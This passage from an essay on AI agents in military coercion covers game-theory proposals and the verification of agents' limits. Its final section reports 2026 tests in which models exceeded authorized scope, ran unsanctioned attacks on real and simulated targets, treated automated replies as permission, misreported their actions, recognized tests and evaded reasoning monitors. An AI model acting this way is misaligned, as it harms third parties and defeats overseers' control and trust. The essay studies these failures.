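DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure. Country 2's program reveals the information only if country 1's program is already committed to a settlement that leaves the weak point alone. Otherwise, it punishes country 1. They prove that such programs can support any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without hurting the other, as long as each side gets at least what it could secure while being punished. In the version based on Oesterheld's program, a cheat can still gain from the occasional unconditional cooperation. The gain is at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game if the program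 cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time, and at most about 11 percent if it does so 5 percent of the time.

Sharing code can give away secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code that governs strategy separate from the code that holds private information. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a sealed computer, which would release only what the agents had agreed to disclose and would erase its contents if a copy tried to send out more. They present this as an ideal, and say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough to reach it.

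### Threatening something harmless

Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, would make threats less destructive when they fail. Suppose B lets an AI agent bargain for it, and trains the agent to treat losing a certain empty building as just as bad as losing a power station. If A can verify this, it can threaten the building instead and expect the same concessions. If the bargaining fails, A destroys the building and B keeps its electricity. If A carries out its threat in 30 percent of crises, and B loses 5 each time the power station is destroyed, the surrogate goal would reduce B's average loss per crisis from 1.5 to almost nothing, and A would do as well as before.

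Oesterheld and Conitzer placed this idea in a general theory of safe Pareto improvements, changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off no matter how the players would have acted in the original game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes how such guarantees rely on the assumption, roughly, that agents will play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the labels on their actions and outcomes. A and B can therefore agree to substitute the empty building without agreeing on who ought to win.

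The substitution works only if B's government cannot overrule its agent when A threatens the building. Otherwise B would let the building burn, and A would go back to threatening the power station. Threats may also become more common, because a government that would hesitate to black out a city in winter might readily threaten an empty building.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments that the other side can verify only after the event. These require less transparency, since B can count the craters after a strike. But B has to decide whether to comply before then, so later verification restrains A only if A would lose something by being caught breaking its commitment.

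Agents could also agree on what to do if their demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate if the two sides' usual programs would produce a bad outcome for both, switching to an outcome that is better for both. In the example of the disputed province, war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so their agents could switch from war to a division that gives 60 to A and 40 to B. But each side might be tempted to demand more, because a clash would then be less harmful.

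| Idea | What each side must be able to check | What a cheat could do |
|---|---|---|
| Program equilibrium | The program that will decide for the other side | Show a peaceful program and run an aggressive one |
| Conditional disclosure | The other side's program and the truth of what it discloses | Learn of a weak point and attack it |
| Surrogate goals | That the other side's agent has the substitute goal and its government will not interfere | Ignore threats against the substitute |

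### Why strike at all?

If B can read the policy of A's agent, it already knows when the agent will attack and when it will stop. A demonstration strike would then cause damage while adding little to what B knows about the agent's resolve and restraint, because both are part of its policy. The strike is more likely to add information when B is unsure about things that the agent's program can't show.

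One of these is whether A can do the harm it threatens. Suppose B verifies a policy with p at 0.9 but sees only a 50 percent chance that A's new missile can get through its defences. B's expected loss from refusing is 2.25 (5 × 0.9 × 0.5), so it refuses. A could hand over the missile's design, but if this gave B a 60 percent chance of stopping the missile, B's expected loss would fall to 1.8. If A instead fires one missile at an empty hangar, B learns that the missile works but not much about how. If B is left with a 10 percent chance of stopping the next one, its expected loss from refusing is 4.05, and it complies.

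The best remaining reason for A to carry out a demonstration strike is therefore that it has a capability it would lose by disclosing it. Even then, the strike has to reveal less than disclosure would, and a strike with a cyber tool often reveals too much. Conditional disclosure might make the strike unnecessary if a sealed computer could analyse the missile's design and report only that it would work. But B would have to trust a simulation of its own air defences, and A's factories might have built a well-designed missile badly.

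A strike can also provide evidence about the people in charge. A government that can switch its agent off may do so when losses begin. If it lets the agent continue after losing three aircraft, B has evidence that the government is willing to accept losses, which B could not have learned from the agent's code.

One strike within the agent's limits is weak evidence that the agent keeps to them. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent is faulty, and that a faulty agent exceeds its limits in one strike out of ten. After one strike within the limits, B should lower its estimate only to 47 percent. A would have to strike B ten times, staying within the limits each time, to bring the estimate down to 26 percent.

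### What B would have to check

Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can verify some limits. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could identify the SS-20 by measuring the neutrons its warheads gave off. Such treaties let inspectors verify ceilings on weapons, but not when a government would use the weapons it kept.

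Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI systems lack comparable methods of verification. Researchers in interpretability, the most relevant field, try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal workings, but they can't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. The rule in Tennenholtz's program takes only a line or two, but a large language model has no such line to read because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained separately could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated.

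Even if B could read the program perfectly, B would need to know that A was using it, because A could show B one program and connect another to its missiles. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can show whether two copies of a program match. But B would have to trust the computer that reported the fingerprint, and that computer would be inside A's military headquarters. A has good reason to keep B's equipment and inspectors out, because B might also use them to learn where to attack.

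The limit also has to cover every agent that A controls. Ten copies of an agent, each with a ceiling of 2, could together do harm of 20. An agent could also stay within its own limit while giving the rest of the work to other programs. The number of agents can be large. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, by OpenAI's account, over a thousand agents were involved in the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. B might verify every agent that A showed it and still not know whether A had others.

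An honest agent may misjudge the harm it does. Suppose it chooses only strikes that it expects to do harm of 2, but one in ten does harm of 20. The average harm is then 3.8, almost twice the ceiling. A and B may also disagree about how to count harm. An agent trained on A's values could regard a night without electricity as minor, while B regards it as an attack on its hospitals.

Finally, A may change the agent after B has inspected it. If A has a 5 percent chance each month of doing this without B noticing, B's inspection has only a 54 percent chance of still being valid after a year. A ban on changes would be dangerous, because A's government may need to correct or shut down a faulty agent. But any means of doing so also lets A break its promise to B.

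B can most easily verify limits outside the agent's program. If A gives its agent four missiles and no way of getting more, B may be able to count them by satellite without understanding the agent. But this only sets a maximum on the force the agent can use, which can reassure B without giving it a reason to comply.

### Racing to commit first

If B can verify A's commitments, A has more to gain by making one early. In the example of the province, suppose normal negotiation would give 60 to A and 40 to B. Each side can instead bind its agent in advance to a tougher demand, 69 for A or 49 for B. If both do so, they go to war because their demands are incompatible.

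| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 51, B gets 49 |
| A commits | A gets 69, B gets 31 | War: A gets 50, B gets 30 |

Each side gains 9 by committing if the other waits, and loses only 1 by committing if the other commits too. If they choose at the same time, in one equilibrium each commits 90 percent of the time, so they go to war 81 percent of the time. There are also two peaceful equilibria, in which one side commits and the other gives way, but each side prefers the one in which it commits.

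AI agents could make such races more dangerous by binding themselves faster than their opponents can read the commitment. An agent that commits before checking the other side's demand also gives up the chance to learn that the two demands are incompatible. Conditional programs can help because they let an agent promise to wait as long as the other does. Renegotiation can also help if both agents build it into their programs before the crisis. But the agents still have to choose the same settlement, and DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that cooperation can fail when several efficient outcomes seem fair.

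### Whether current agents keep to their limits

A verified limit would be of little use if agents often ignored limits their own side had set. Developers and government testers gathered a good deal of evidence in 2026 about whether agents do this, mostly from computer security tests. None of these tests involved a promise to an enemy.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports the results of a test OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident. The test measured whether a model would exceed its authorized scope when its task was difficult or impossible. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own test of the same two models and an older one. It measured how often the models completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches targets through software they rely on, when such attacks were outside the exercise's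 scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates.

| Model | OpenAI's test: exceeded its scope | AISI's simulation: completed an unsanctioned attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0%, in a smaller set of tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48%, without additional safeguards | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's and AISI's tests rank GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders. The tests used different tasks, and AISI's rate depends on skill as well as willingness, since a less capable model might attempt an attack and fail. But an opponent that had seen only OpenAI's result would have badly misjudged how Astra behaved in AISI's simulation. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

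An agent can pass many tests in a row and still have a fairly high rate of failure. An agent that exceeds its limits 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 tests in a row. Over 50 real operations, it has a 78 percent chance of exceeding them at least once.

AISI ran its test inside a simulation, with the classifiers that normally block such attacks switched off. Even after AISI clarified that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Eastern Eye adds that Astra sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway.

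AISI thinks the main limitation of its simulation is that the model may have recognized it as one and behaved differently as a result. A model that thinks nothing is real may be less careful. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

Two other models had already done something similar on the live internet. In July AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers traced them to a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 independent failures. OpenAI notes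 that the agents had no explicit instructions about which uses of the open internet were allowed. This omission may explain some of the breaches, but wartime orders can also be incomplete.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and then shelved it. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and how it communicated its actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In tests it sometimes continued without asking for permission and misreported what it had done. OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and Mint describes a trade-off between that persistence and avoiding unauthorized actions. A military agent would face the same trade-off, since its commanders would want it to keep going under fire but also to stop at its limit.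 An opponent also couldn't use the agent's records to check whether it had stayed within that limit if the agent misreported its actions.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The company's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or whether a model acts as people intend. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If an agent can tell an inspection from a real operation, it could behave well under inspection and still break the limit in a war, so its good behaviour under inspection is what Jervis called a signal.
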